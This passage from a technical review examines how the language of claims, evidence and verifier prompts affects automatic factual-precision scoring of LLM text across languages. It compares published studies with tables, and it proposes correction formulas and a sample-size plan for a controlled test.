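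Checking the editions separately also avoids giving a model a mix of passages and asking it to settle the dispute, when it may favour the English one. A person can look up the sources that each article cites. The local edition deserves some weight on claims about local people, given Vu and colleagues' results in Spanish and Arabic, but its editors may share a national view of a war or a border. Editions can also agree and still be wrong, because many articles in smaller Wikipedias began as translations from English and may have copied the same mistake.

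## The language in which the verdict is reached

Many models read English better than Bengali, so a verifier could reach different verdicts on the same claim and article in the two languages. To measure this, researchers have to keep the claims and evidence fixed and change only the language.

Vu and colleagues came close to doing that. As in their retrieval test, they used Google Translate to put the claims and the local Wikipedia page into English. This time, four models judged the original and English versions. GPT-4 had extracted the claims in the original language before they were translated, so this test can't show whether translation helps or harms decomposition.

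The table gives each verifier's accuracy before and after translation, in percent, measured against human labels based on the whole internet.

| Verifier | Spanish, by Gemini | Arabic, by Gemini | Bengali, by Gemini | Bengali, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.9 → 78.2 | 73.4 → 81.6 | 55.6 → 73.3 | 59.0 → 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 79.5 → 82.6 | 65.2 → 79.6 | 70.0 → 83.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 74.3 → 69.0 | 77.9 → 76.3 | 60.6 → 67.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 |
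| GPT-4 | 86.2 → 84.9 | 85.9 → 84.1 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 90.9 → 86.4 |

Translation helped Mistral and GPT-3.5 a lot in Bengali, less in Arabic and hardly at all in Spanish. GPT-4, the most accurate verifier, scored slightly lower with translation in every column. These are again single runs, so a drop of one or two points may be due to chance.

GPT-4 was also more accurate in Bengali than any of the other three models were in English. An evaluator using Mistral on Gemini's Bengali biographies could gain 18 points by translating them, or 30 by switching to GPT-4 and leaving them in Bengali.

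### Better judgment or more lenient judgment

Since most of the claims were true, a verifier could become more accurate just by accepting more of them. Vu and colleagues also report the share of claims each verifier accepted, which is enough to distinguish this effect from an improvement in separating true claims from false ones.

Let $b$ be the share of claims that the human labels support, $q$ the share that the verifier accepts, and $a$ its accuracy. The share of claims that are both supported and accepted is

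$$t = \frac{a + b + q - 1}{2}$$

The verifier accepts $t/b$ of the supported claims and wrongly accepts $(q-t)/(1-b)$ of the unsupported ones. For Mistral in Bengali, $a$ is 0.556, $b$ is 0.818 and $q$ is 0.450, so $t$ is 0.412, and Mistral accepted only half of the supported claims. The same calculation for all four verifiers gives these percentages for Gemini's Bengali biographies:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
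|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50 → 71 | 79 → 83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 → 82 | 67 → 68 |
| Gemini Pro | 53 → 60 | 96 → 97 |
| GPT-4 | 87 → 85 | 83 → 79 |

After translation, Mistral and GPT-3.5 accepted many more of the true claims and no more of the false ones. Their judgment had improved.

Some of that improvement could come from retrieval, which also works better in English. But translating the claims still helped when Vu and colleagues reran the test with no evidence, so that each model had to rely on memory. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 68.7% and GPT-3.5's from 71.5% to 80.2%. In Bengali, Mistral had practically been guessing, accepting 61% of the supported claims and 60% of the unsupported ones. In English, it accepted 71% and 40%.

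### Verdicts from memory

GPT-4's results are harder to interpret because it often ignored the evidence. It scored 86.0% on Gemini's Bengali biographies, compared with 74.1% for native speakers using the same Wikipedia page and 82% for accepting every claim, so it must have used information that wasn't on the page.

Vu and colleagues found the same thing when they examined 180 claims on which GPT-4 disagreed with annotators who had used Wikipedia. In 100 of them, the Wikipedia page didn't support GPT-4's verdict but other sources did. In another 23, GPT-4 accepted a claim that neither the page nor any other source supported. The counts for Gemini were 35 and 6. GPT-4's correct verdicts from outside the page were most common in Bengali (40, compared with 31 in Arabic and 29 in Spanish), where the Wikipedia pages contained the least information.

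One of the paper's examples shows how memory can mislead a verifier. An Arabic biography included the claim that Lucy Stone, an American campaigner for women's votes, helped found the National Woman Suffrage Association. The verifier accepted the claim, although it wasn't on the page. Stone had instead helped found a rival group, the American Woman Suffrage Association.

FActScore's definition makes it an error to accept a true claim that the source omits. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a claim is true may welcome GPT-4's knowledge from outside the source, but GPT-4 was much better at recognising true claims from memory than at catching false ones. Without the page, it still accepted 90% of the supported claims in Gemini's Bengali biographies, but it rejected only 35% of the unsupported ones, compared with 83% when it had the page. Translating the claims into English raised the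 rejection rate without the page from 35% to 55%, so GPT-4 seems to have recalled more when it read in English.

A model's memory is also less reliable for the languages whose articles have the most gaps. In *FactNet*, a collection linking facts to Wikipedia passages in 316 languages, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 2,000 factual questions without giving it any documents. It got 22% wrong in the group of languages with the most text and 44% wrong in the group with the least. In English, it got 34% of the questions about dates wrong, which matters for biographies because they contain many dates.

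GPT-4's larger loss, on the Bengali biographies it had generated, probably has a different cause. Its accuracy on them fell from 91.6% to 83.1% after translation even when it was given no page, so badly translated evidence can't be the whole explanation. Gemini's accuracy on the same claims fell from 84.1% to 73.1%, but GPT-3.5's rose.

Errors in the translated claims could produce such a fall. Of the claims in these biographies, 97.5% were true, so if Google Translate changed a name or a date, it almost always made a true claim false. A good verifier would then reject the altered claim, and the test would count that as a mistake because the human labels apply to the original. A weak verifier could still score higher with translation if it performed poorly on Bengali text.

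### Translating refuted claims from Greek and Romanian

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026) reports much larger gains from translation. It uses 190 claims in each of four languages, all checked by professional fact-checkers. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checkers' article, from which GPT-4o mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. GPT-4o mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English. Two small models then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The table gives their accuracy in percent.

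| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

For Llama, translation nearly tripled accuracy in Romanian. Qwen started higher and gained much less, which fits the pattern that weaker verifiers benefit most.

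However, the test can't distinguish better judgment from a greater tendency to answer "refuted". No claim was labelled "supported", and the stated method counts only the refuted claims, so a model that always answered "refuted" would get a perfect score. The published figures don't quite follow that method, though. They correspond to whole numbers of claims out of all 190, and the German figure for Llama implies 134 correct answers, although only 109 German claims were refuted.

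As a partial check, two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, rated the logic of each model's explanations from 1 to 5. For Llama's explanations of its verdicts on the Romanian claims, translation raised DeepSeek's average rating only from 2.5 to 2.6, and GPT-4.1's from 2.6 to 2.7. Llama's accuracy nearly tripled while these ratings barely rose, so much of the gain may have come from choosing "refuted" more often. In Greek, the ratings rose by 0.3 and 0.5, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

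The paper describes translating only the claims. It lists evidence sets in English, German, Greek and Romanian, and mentions no translated articles. If the articles stayed in Greek and Romanian, Llama compared English claims with foreign-language text, whereas a translate-first pipeline normally gives the verifier both in English.

The remaining gap to English is also hard to interpret. The label distributions differ too much across the four languages for the claim sets to be versions of the same 190 claims, so Llama's 80% on the English claims isn't the score it would have reached on a perfect translation of the Romanian ones.

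### The language of the claim and the language of the evidence

Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, varied the language of the claim and the language of the evidence separately. They took 2,442 English claims, each with a text and an image as evidence, and used Google's translation service to translate the claims and texts into eight languages. Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model that reads text and images, then judged the claims in all 81 combinations of claim and evidence language. With everything in English, the model was 55.0% accurate, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible verdicts.

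| Language | Only the claim in this language | Only the evidence in this language | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 54.6 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Japanese | 54.5 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| Javanese | 48.3 | 47.7 | 45.2 |
| Welsh | 46.4 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Māori | 42.8 | 38.7 | 35.4 |
| Tigrinya | 40.1 | 37.0 | 35.0 |

Trieu and colleagues conclude that the language of the evidence is the dominant cause of the losses. It mattered more than the claim's language in every row, probably because the evidence is much longer, but the claim's language mattered too. Putting only the claim into Tigrinya lowered the score by 15 points, and putting only the evidence into Tigrinya lowered it by 18.

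For the four low-resource languages, pairing the untranslated claim with English evidence recovered three to seven points compared with keeping both in the original language. An evaluator can get that benefit without translating anything if suitable English evidence exists.

Translating everything back into English helped surprisingly little. Trieu and colleagues used NLLB-200 to translate the claims and evidence before a model judged them. This raised accuracy, averaged over the evidence's four low-resource languages, by only 0.7 points for Qwen3-VL and by 1.2 and 2.7 points for two other small models. When each model translated the text itself first, the gains were 0.8, 0.3 and 2.5 points, and Qwen3-VL took about 20 times as long.

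The choice of translator probably explains much of the difference from Vu and colleagues' results, because a verifier can't recover details lost in translation, however well it handles English. The translator was a small version of NLLB-200, which was trained on passages of at most 512 tokens, and the evidence was often longer. Trieu and colleagues had avoided NLLB-200 for this reason when they built the dataset. The text had also already been machine-translated once.

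The paper's own method, ORBIT, avoids translation. It measures how the model's internal representation of a text differs between English and another language, then corrects for the average difference while the model reads. This raised accuracy on evidence in low-resource languages by 2.1, 1.7 and 3.9 points in the three models, more than translation did. Most of the gap to English remained.

### The language of the question to the verifier

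The verifier's prompt contains an instruction, such as "Is this correct? Answer True or False", and an evaluator has to choose a language for that too. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this choice in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three sets, in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language. Each model then judged each of its answers six times, with the instruction in a different language each time. The question and answer did not change, and the words "True" and "False" stayed in English. This produced 6.2 million judgments. The models had no evidence to read, so the experiment tests only part of what a FActScore verifier does.

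Yeom and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "True" relative to "False". The language of the instruction had little effect on how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score for each question set changed by at most 0.02.

The language of the instruction had a somewhat larger effect on calibration, or how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers. The average mismatch ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 across the question sets, and changing the instruction's language moved it by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the smallest mismatch on all three sets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the largest.

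Calibration matters for factual precision because the score counts the claims that pass a cut-off. If an instruction in another language makes the model less confident about everything, more claims fail, even though their order from most to least likely hasn't changed.

Individual verdicts can change completely with the language of the instruction. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its confidence in that answer was 1.00 with an English or French instruction, 0.18 with a Korean one, 0.03 with a Japanese one and almost zero with a Chinese or Hindi one. Yeom and colleagues picked this example because it had the widest range among 109 human-checked cases, so it isn't typical.

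Writing the instruction in the language of the answer helped in some combinations. On questions about the history, geography and culture associated with each language, it improved the separation of right and wrong answers by 0.028. But when the question and answer shared a language, as in a Korean reply to a Korean prompt, the estimated effects add up to an improvement of only about 0.002. An evaluator can reasonably keep the instruction in English, as long as the instruction stays the same throughout a comparison.

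Yeom and colleagues also found that an automatic judge can be stricter in one language than another even when it is given the correct answer. They had a separate model mark the answers and compared its marks with those of human reviewers. On the same set of cultural questions, the judge's acceptance rate matched the reviewers' in English and Korean but was 14 percentage points lower in Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, the true difference could be anywhere from a few points to more than 20.

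### Training a verifier on translated claims

An evaluator with no good verifier for a language can train one, either on data machine-translated into that language or on data from other languages in which people wrote the evidence themselves. To compare the two, Shen and colleagues trained one verifier on claims in ten high-resource languages, with evidence from each language's Wikipedia edition, and another of the same design on the same claims after NLLB-200 had translated them into the target language.

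Both verifiers then judged claims from existing fact-checking datasets in languages outside the original ten. The score is F1 averaged over the possible verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Across seven languages in one dataset, the verifier trained on untranslated text averaged 0.462 and the one trained on translations averaged 0.387. Across five languages in a second dataset, they averaged 0.394 and 0.321, respectively.

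Training on untranslated data gave better results in every language. In the first dataset, the difference was largest in Arabic (0.437 against 0.351) and smallest in Dutch (0.483 against 0.421). Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to translation errors, which can leave a training claim with the wrong label.

Neither verifier translated the test claims into English, so the comparison does not directly support checking claims in the original language over translating them first. Both verifiers used XLM-R, a much older and smaller model than current chatbots, and neither reached 0.5 in any language. The result mainly matters to someone building a cheap verifier to run on their own machines.

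### How much a stronger verifier can still gain

*AfrIFact* tests a larger and more recent verifier, GPT-5.2. Humans translated the dataset's health claims and documents from English, so a model judging the English version receives roughly what a perfect translator would produce. The table shows accuracy in percent when the models had the whole document and chose between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information".

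| Verifier | English | Amharic | Swahili | Wolof | Average of the ten African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 71.7 | 74.4 | 44.6 | 60.7 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy was about six points lower on average outside English, and Gemma's was 19 points lower. When the prompt also identified the relevant sentences, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 83.2% in English and an average of 78.6% in the African languages. The gap was still only about five points, and mistakes by the human translators may account for some of it.

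*AfrIFact* didn't test machine translation into English, and none of the studies discussed here tests a newer frontier model as a verifier in a low-resource language. But its figures do give a rough limit on how many errors a translator can make before translation stops being worthwhile. Let $a_E$ be the verifier's accuracy in English and $a_L$ its accuracy in the original language. Suppose the translator alters the meaning of a share $e$ of the claims or their evidence, and each of those claims then gets the wrong verdict. Translation raises accuracy only if $(1-e)a_E > a_L$, or

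$$e < 1 - \frac{a_L}{a_E}$$

With Gemma as the verifier, the translator could spoil almost 24% of the claims, on average, before translation did more harm than good. With GPT-5.2, the average limit is 6.5%, with limits of 3.9% for Swahili, 1.5% for Amharic and 12% for Wolof. So little Wolof text exists for training, however, that a translator could easily spoil more than 12% of the claims.

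## Comparing scores across languages

A model that scores 61% in English and 49% in Chinese may make more mistakes when it writes Chinese, or the pipeline may judge Chinese text more harshly. Let $f$ be the automatic score, $h$ the score that human annotators would give with the same evidence, and $e = h - f$ the pipeline's error. Then

$$h_{en} - h_{zh} = (f_{en} - f_{zh}) + (e_{en} - e_{zh})$$

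The left side is the gap an evaluator wants to know, but the pipeline supplies only the first bracket on the right. If the pipeline's error is the same in both languages, the second bracket is zero and the measured gap is correct, even if both scores are wrong.

### GPT-4 in nine languages

Shafayat and colleagues measured both bracketed terms, but on different texts. The scores come from GPT-4's biographies of 80 national leaders, and the errors come from the round-trip test, which used older English biographies. The last column adds the two.

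| Language | Score | Error (human minus automatic) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0.619 |
| German | 0.627 | −0.007 | 0.620 |
| Swahili | 0.619 | −0.015 | 0.604 |
| English | 0.615 | −0.014 | 0.601 |
| French | 0.613 | −0.004 | 0.609 |
| Bengali | 0.582 | +0.027 | 0.609 |
| Arabic | 0.515 | +0.021 | 0.536 |
| Chinese | 0.487 | +0.040 | 0.527 |
| Korean | 0.487 | +0.009 | 0.496 |

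The gap between English and Chinese shrinks from 12.8 points to 7.4, so the pipeline may account for about two fifths of the original gap. Bengali's deficit disappears. Six of the nine languages are now within two points of each other, while Arabic, Chinese and Korean remain clearly lower.

The adjustment is rough because each error has a standard error of about 0.02, and GPT-4's own Chinese may be harder to translate than the Chinese in the round trip. The remaining Chinese gap is only about two standard errors from zero when the variation between leaders is included.

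Different kinds of failure can also produce the same gap in average scores. GPT-4's Chinese scores had a standard deviation of 0.230, compared with 0.086 in English. Suppose a fifth of the Chinese biographies scored zero, perhaps because GPT-4 described the wrong subject, and the rest were as good as the English ones. The average would be about 0.49 and the standard deviation about 0.26, close to the real figures. A plot of the individual scores would help to distinguish this problem from a slightly higher error rate in every biography.

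Comparing several models helps to separate the model from the pipeline. Shafayat and colleagues scored other models on the same task:

| Model | English | Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

If the pipeline took the same number of points off every Bengali biography, it would change both models' gaps equally, so a fixed penalty can't explain why Claude's gap is 34 points wider than GPT-4o's. But the penalty may vary if one model's Bengali is harder to translate.

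Scoring methods can hide gaps between languages as well as create them. Yeom and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice questions in several languages. Accuracy was only 3.8 points lower for Hindi questions than for English ones when an automatic judge scored the answers, but 19.8 points lower when the researchers checked which option each model had chosen. The judge had marked many wrong answers as correct. The true gap may be smaller than 19.8 points, because reviewers found serious faults in up to 10 of 24 sampled questions in Hindi and Chinese, compared with two of 24 in English.

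### Three set-ups in 19 languages

Chataigner and colleagues compared the two main pipelines on a much larger scale. Their 485 subjects all had Wikipedia pages in every language, and the group leans heavily towards Americans. Two sizes each of Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 wrote the biographies, with three wordings of the request. The researchers then scored them in three set-ups:

- **English prompt, translated response:** the prompt asks in English for a biography in, say, Korean. GPT-4 translates the response, and the verifier uses English Wikipedia.
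- **Local prompt, translated response:** the prompt is in Korean, and the remaining steps are the same.
- **Local prompt, native response:** the prompt is in Korean, and the verifier checks the untranslated response against Korean Wikipedia.

The table gives the average score over all six models, in percent.

| Languages | English prompt, translated | Local prompt, translated | Local prompt, native |
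|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

For medium-resource languages, the last two columns differ by 13.5 points. The evidence changed along with the language of the text, so this gap does not by itself show a defect in native-language scoring. The local article may have been too short, the extractor or verifier may have worked less well in that language, or the translation may have corrected mistakes. Chataigner and colleagues had no human labels for these biographies, so we can't tell which score was closer to the truth.

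Evidence coverage alone doesn't explain the pattern. If it were the only cause, the native score divided by the translated score would show how much of the relevant information each local Wikipedia covers, relative to the English edition. That ratio is 84% for high-resource languages, 78% for medium-resource ones and 93% for low-resource ones. The Swahili and Javanese Wikipedias are unlikely to be more complete than the French and Japanese ones. Something else must have lowered the translated scores in low-resource languages or raised the native ones.

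The small difference in the low-resource row also hides large differences between models. Llama 3 70B scored 67.4% with translation and 49.8% without it. Aya 8B did better without translation, scoring 41.7% compared with 28.4%, and Aya 35B and Qwen2 7B also did better without it. These effects almost cancel out when each model has equal weight, giving averages of 45.6% with translation and 44.4% without it.

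Even in English, where the set-ups should barely differ, the scores vary by up to 3.4 points. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt. For the same person, the scores from the three wordings had a standard deviation of about 5 points in English and 9 or 10 in low-resource languages.

The first two columns make a cleaner comparison because only the prompt language changes. In low-resource languages, prompting in the local language lowered the average score by 9.3 points. The translator, verifier and evidence stayed the same, so much of this drop probably comes from the models under test. But Chataigner and colleagues discarded responses that were in the wrong language or had too few distinct words. Few responses in Malay and Javanese remained, and the two columns may not cover the same mix of people and languages. A fairer comparison would include only people for whom every set-up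 produced a usable response.

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps when models wrote about rivers, natural disasters and cars. GPT-5's texts about rivers scored 55% in English and 38% in Chinese. The researchers used Llama to evaluate the English texts and Qwen for the Chinese ones, with a different Wikipedia for each. To test the Chinese evaluator, they translated the original FActScore claims and evidence into Chinese. Even with full articles as evidence, its average score was 53.9%, almost eight points below the human annotators' 61.7%.

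Adding Wikipedia search results then widened the score gap between the same two sets of river texts from 17 points to 36, although GPT-5's knowledge of rivers hadn't changed. The English score rose to 56%, while the Chinese score fell to 20%, possibly because the retriever ranked irrelevant Chinese passages too high.

### Why precision needs a claim count

Factual precision doesn't measure how much information a text contains. When Vu and colleagues had people check GPT-4's biographies against the internet, the Spanish and Bengali ones scored almost the same. In the larger set of biographies, however, the Bengali ones contained little more than half as many claims, so Bengali readers got much less information from text that was about as reliable.

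The number of supported claims can therefore differ between languages by more than precision does. In the translate-first results from Chataigner and colleagues, multiplying the average claim count by the average score gives roughly 59 supported claims per response in English and 16 in low-resource languages. The low-resource figure is little more than a quarter of the English one, although the average score is two thirds of the English score.

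Short responses can reverse which language scores higher. GPT-4o mini scored 0.65 in Swahili and 0.54 in English on Shafayat and colleagues' task. Its knowledge of national leaders may be better in Swahili, or it may have made fewer claims in Swahili and kept to ones that are easy to get right. Shafayat and colleagues recommend considering the number of correct claims alongside the score.

The counts should come from the same extractor, ideally with a human check in each language. Evaluators should also report how many prompts produced a usable response. Only 60 of Gemini's 100 Bengali biographies were relevant, and the score covers only those 60.

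### Rankings within one language

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is more accurate in Bengali, and that question is easier to answer. Vu and colleagues took the models' claims from the original FActScore study, translated them into eight languages and had Mistral 7B and BLOOMZ judge them. Within each language, the model rankings largely agreed with the reference ranking, but the scores varied noticeably between languages even though the claims were the same. Vu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is suitable for comparing models in one language but not a model's performance across languages.

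Their native biographies show the same thing. The table gives the percentage of claims in Gemini's biographies that people and automatic verifiers accepted. The automatic verifiers used one Wikipedia page in the local language.

| Judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, using the internet | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| People, using one Wikipedia page | 75.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
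| GPT-3.5 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 59.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.3 | 56.4 | 43.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 57.5 | 45.0 |

Mistral scored Gemini 27 points higher for accuracy in Spanish than in Bengali. People using the same kind of Wikipedia page found a gap of 17.5 points, and people using the internet found a gap of one point. About 17 of Mistral's 27 points therefore come from the evidence and about ten from Mistral itself. Three of the four verifiers ranked Bengali last, whereas people with internet access ranked it well above Arabic.

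Yet all four verifiers scored GPT-4's biographies higher than Gemini's in every language, as the human annotators did. The verifiers ranked the two models the same way after Vu and colleagues translated the claims and evidence into English. This ranking was an easy test, because people using the internet had put GPT-4 ahead by 14 to 21 points.

Chataigner and colleagues' results allow a harder test with six models. The translated and native set-ups rank the models in the same order for low- and medium-resource languages, although for low-resource languages the gap between first and last shrinks from 39 points to 12. The order changes for high-resource languages, where the translated scores are closer together. Llama 3 70B falls from third to fifth, and Aya 8B rises from fourth to second. A pipeline can therefore identify large differences between models but be unreliable for small ones.

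A ranking of models in one language may not hold in another. When Yeom and colleagues switched the question, answer and verifier instruction from English to other languages, six pairs of models swapped places on accuracy. The best verifier in an English trial may also be a poor choice for Swahili. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) compared models acting as judges in eight languages, and 7 of the 15 pairs changed order significantly with the language of the prompt.

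### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimates the share of false or unsupported text in answers from 11 open models in 30 languages, without splitting the answers into claims. The researchers trained a detector to read a Wikipedia article and a model's answer, then flag each token of the answer that the article contradicts or doesn't support. They trained it on machine translations of an English dataset.

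They then measured the detector's precision $P$ (the share of flagged tokens that are really wrong) and recall $R$ (the share of wrong tokens that it flags) in each language. If it flags $D$ of the $N$ tokens in a collection of answers, the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{P \times D}{R \times N}$$

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens as wrong, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75. About 600 of those flags are correct. They cover three quarters of the wrong tokens, so the estimated total is 800, or 8% of all tokens.

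Measuring $P$ and $R$ requires text with known errors. GPT-4 wrote answers in all 30 languages and inserted errors into them. People also marked the errors in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The detector performed much worse against the human markings, but the formula uses only the ratio of precision to recall. Across 15 combinations of model and language, the error rates from the two kinds of markings had a correlation of 0.83.

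The models' average error rates were between 7% and 12%. Sindhi had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, at 16.8%. The rates did not correlate with the amount of web text or the number of Wikipedia articles in a language. Models wrote longer answers in languages they were better at, so those answers had more wrong tokens in total but not a higher error rate.

This seems to contradict Chataigner and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Ul Islam and colleagues used questions based on articles from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions weren't translations of the Hebrew ones and may have been easier. They also excluded short and little-edited articles, which reduces the problem of thin evidence.

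The correction is also flawed because precision depends on how common errors are, and errors are probably more common in text where GPT-4 inserted them on purpose. A detector that finds 70% of wrong tokens and falsely flags 5% of correct ones has a precision of 0.86 on test text with 30% wrong tokens. If that figure is used for ordinary answers, a true error rate of 5% becomes an estimate of 10%, and a true rate of 10% becomes 14%. One language can therefore have twice the error rate of another and look only 40% worse.

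A different correction avoids this problem and works for FActScore too. Let $q$ be the share of claims that the verifier accepts, $s$ the share of supported claims it accepts, and $u$ the share of unsupported claims it accepts. The corrected score is

$$\frac{q - u}{s - u}$$

An evaluator would estimate $s$ and $u$ from a sample that native speakers have labelled, then apply them to the remaining responses. The method needs a verifier that can tell true claims from false ones. For Mistral on Gemini's Bengali biographies, $s$ was 0.50 and $u$ was 0.21, so a one-point error in $q$ becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected score.

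Without correction, detector errors can look like model errors. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) had models answer questions about a supplied passage and trained a detector for each language. For Qwen3-14B, the detectors flagged at least one token in 2% of English answers, 4% of German, 12% of Danish and 26% of Icelandic. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages, and that tokenizers split text in those languages into more tokens. If a detector falsely flags one token in 200, it will flag about 10% of error-free answers that are 20 tokens long and 18% of those that are 40 tokens long.

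The Danish result is harder to dismiss than the Icelandic one, because the Danish and German detectors were almost equally accurate on test data, at about 90%, yet the Danish rate was three times the German rate.

### A test that would separate the causes

To find out what translation does to a score, an evaluator has to vary one step at a time on text that a model wrote in the language. For Korean, the test could work like this:

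1. A model writes biographies in Korean, with no English original.
2. The same extractor splits each response twice, once in Korean and once from an English translation.
3. The same verifier judges both lists in both languages. This means translating the Korean claims into English and the English claims into Korean.
4. The evidence has the same content throughout. Professional translators prepare a Korean and an English version of each article, and the verifier reads the whole article, so retrieval can't affect the result.
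5. Native Korean speakers who also read English compare both lists with the original response, match claims that have the same meaning, and label every claim against the evidence without knowing which pipeline produced it.

The result is four scores for each response:

| | Verdict in Korean | Verdict in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted from the Korean | $A$ | $B$ |
| Claims extracted from the translation | $C$ | $D$ |

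$A$ is the native-language pipeline and $D$ is the translate-first pipeline. The effect of extracting from a translation is the average of $C - A$ and $D - B$. The effect of judging in English is the average of $B - A$ and $D - C$. The two effects add up to $D - A$.

Suppose the scores are 62% for $A$, 66% for $B$, 60% for $C$ and 67% for $D$. Translate-first scoring ($D$) is then five points higher than original-language scoring ($A$). On average, judging in English raises the score by 5.5 points, and extracting from a translation lowers it by half a point. Comparing the scores with the human labels shows whether the higher score is more accurate. Because $B$ and $C$ involve translating individual claims, the annotators should also mark any claim whose meaning changed in translation.

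Repeating the test in Bengali with the same people as subjects would also answer the question about knowledge. The difference between the human-labelled scores in the two languages would show how much the model's accuracy relative to that evidence differs between them. Any further difference between the automatic scores would come from the pipeline.

None of the studies discussed here has run this test. Yeom and colleagues come closest, but they used short answers and didn't split them into claims. Vu and colleagues varied the language of the verdict but not of the extraction.

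### What to report, and how many responses to test

The evaluator should report four results for each language, along with the average number of claims:

- **Claims lost:** the share of claims in the original response that are missing from each list.
- **Claims added:** the share of claims in each list that the original response doesn't make.
- **Verdict agreement:** how often matched claims get the same verdict in both languages.
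- **Paired score difference:** the average of $D - A$ over the same responses, with a confidence interval.

Verdict agreement can be high by chance. Two verifiers that each accept 80% of claims at random will agree 68% of the time, so the evaluator should also report accuracy in each language. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a one-way measure, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in another language. If 70 of 100 claims get the right verdict in both languages, 15 only in English and 10 only in Korean, this measure is 70/85, or 82%. From Korean to English, it is 70/80, or 88%. Reporting both directions avoids treating English as the standard.

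For the paired difference, the number of responses needed depends on how much $D - A$ varies from one response to the next. With standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true average difference of $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.03$, this gives 171 responses per language. The 0.14 is a stand-in from Multi-FAct, where it measures how far the pipeline's score for a biography typically differs from the human score. Here $\sigma$ should measure how far two pipelines' scores differ on the same response, and a pilot with a few dozen responses would give a better figure.

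| Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Responses per language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 points | 88 |
| 0.14 | 3 points | 171 |
| 0.20 | 3 points | 349 |
| 0.14 | 2 points | 385 |
| 0.14 | 5 points | 62 |

Short responses probably need the larger standard deviation, because each claim has more effect on their scores. Testing whether translation has a different effect in Korean than in Bengali takes about twice as many responses in each language as measuring the effect in one language alone, because both estimates are uncertain.

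If only 60% of Bengali prompts produce a relevant biography, as with Gemini, the evaluator needs 285 prompts to get 171 usable responses. Those responses would contain about 7,900 claims if they averaged 46 each, as GPT-4's Bengali biographies do. Matching the two lists of claims first would reduce the labelling, because a claim with the same meaning in both needs only one label.
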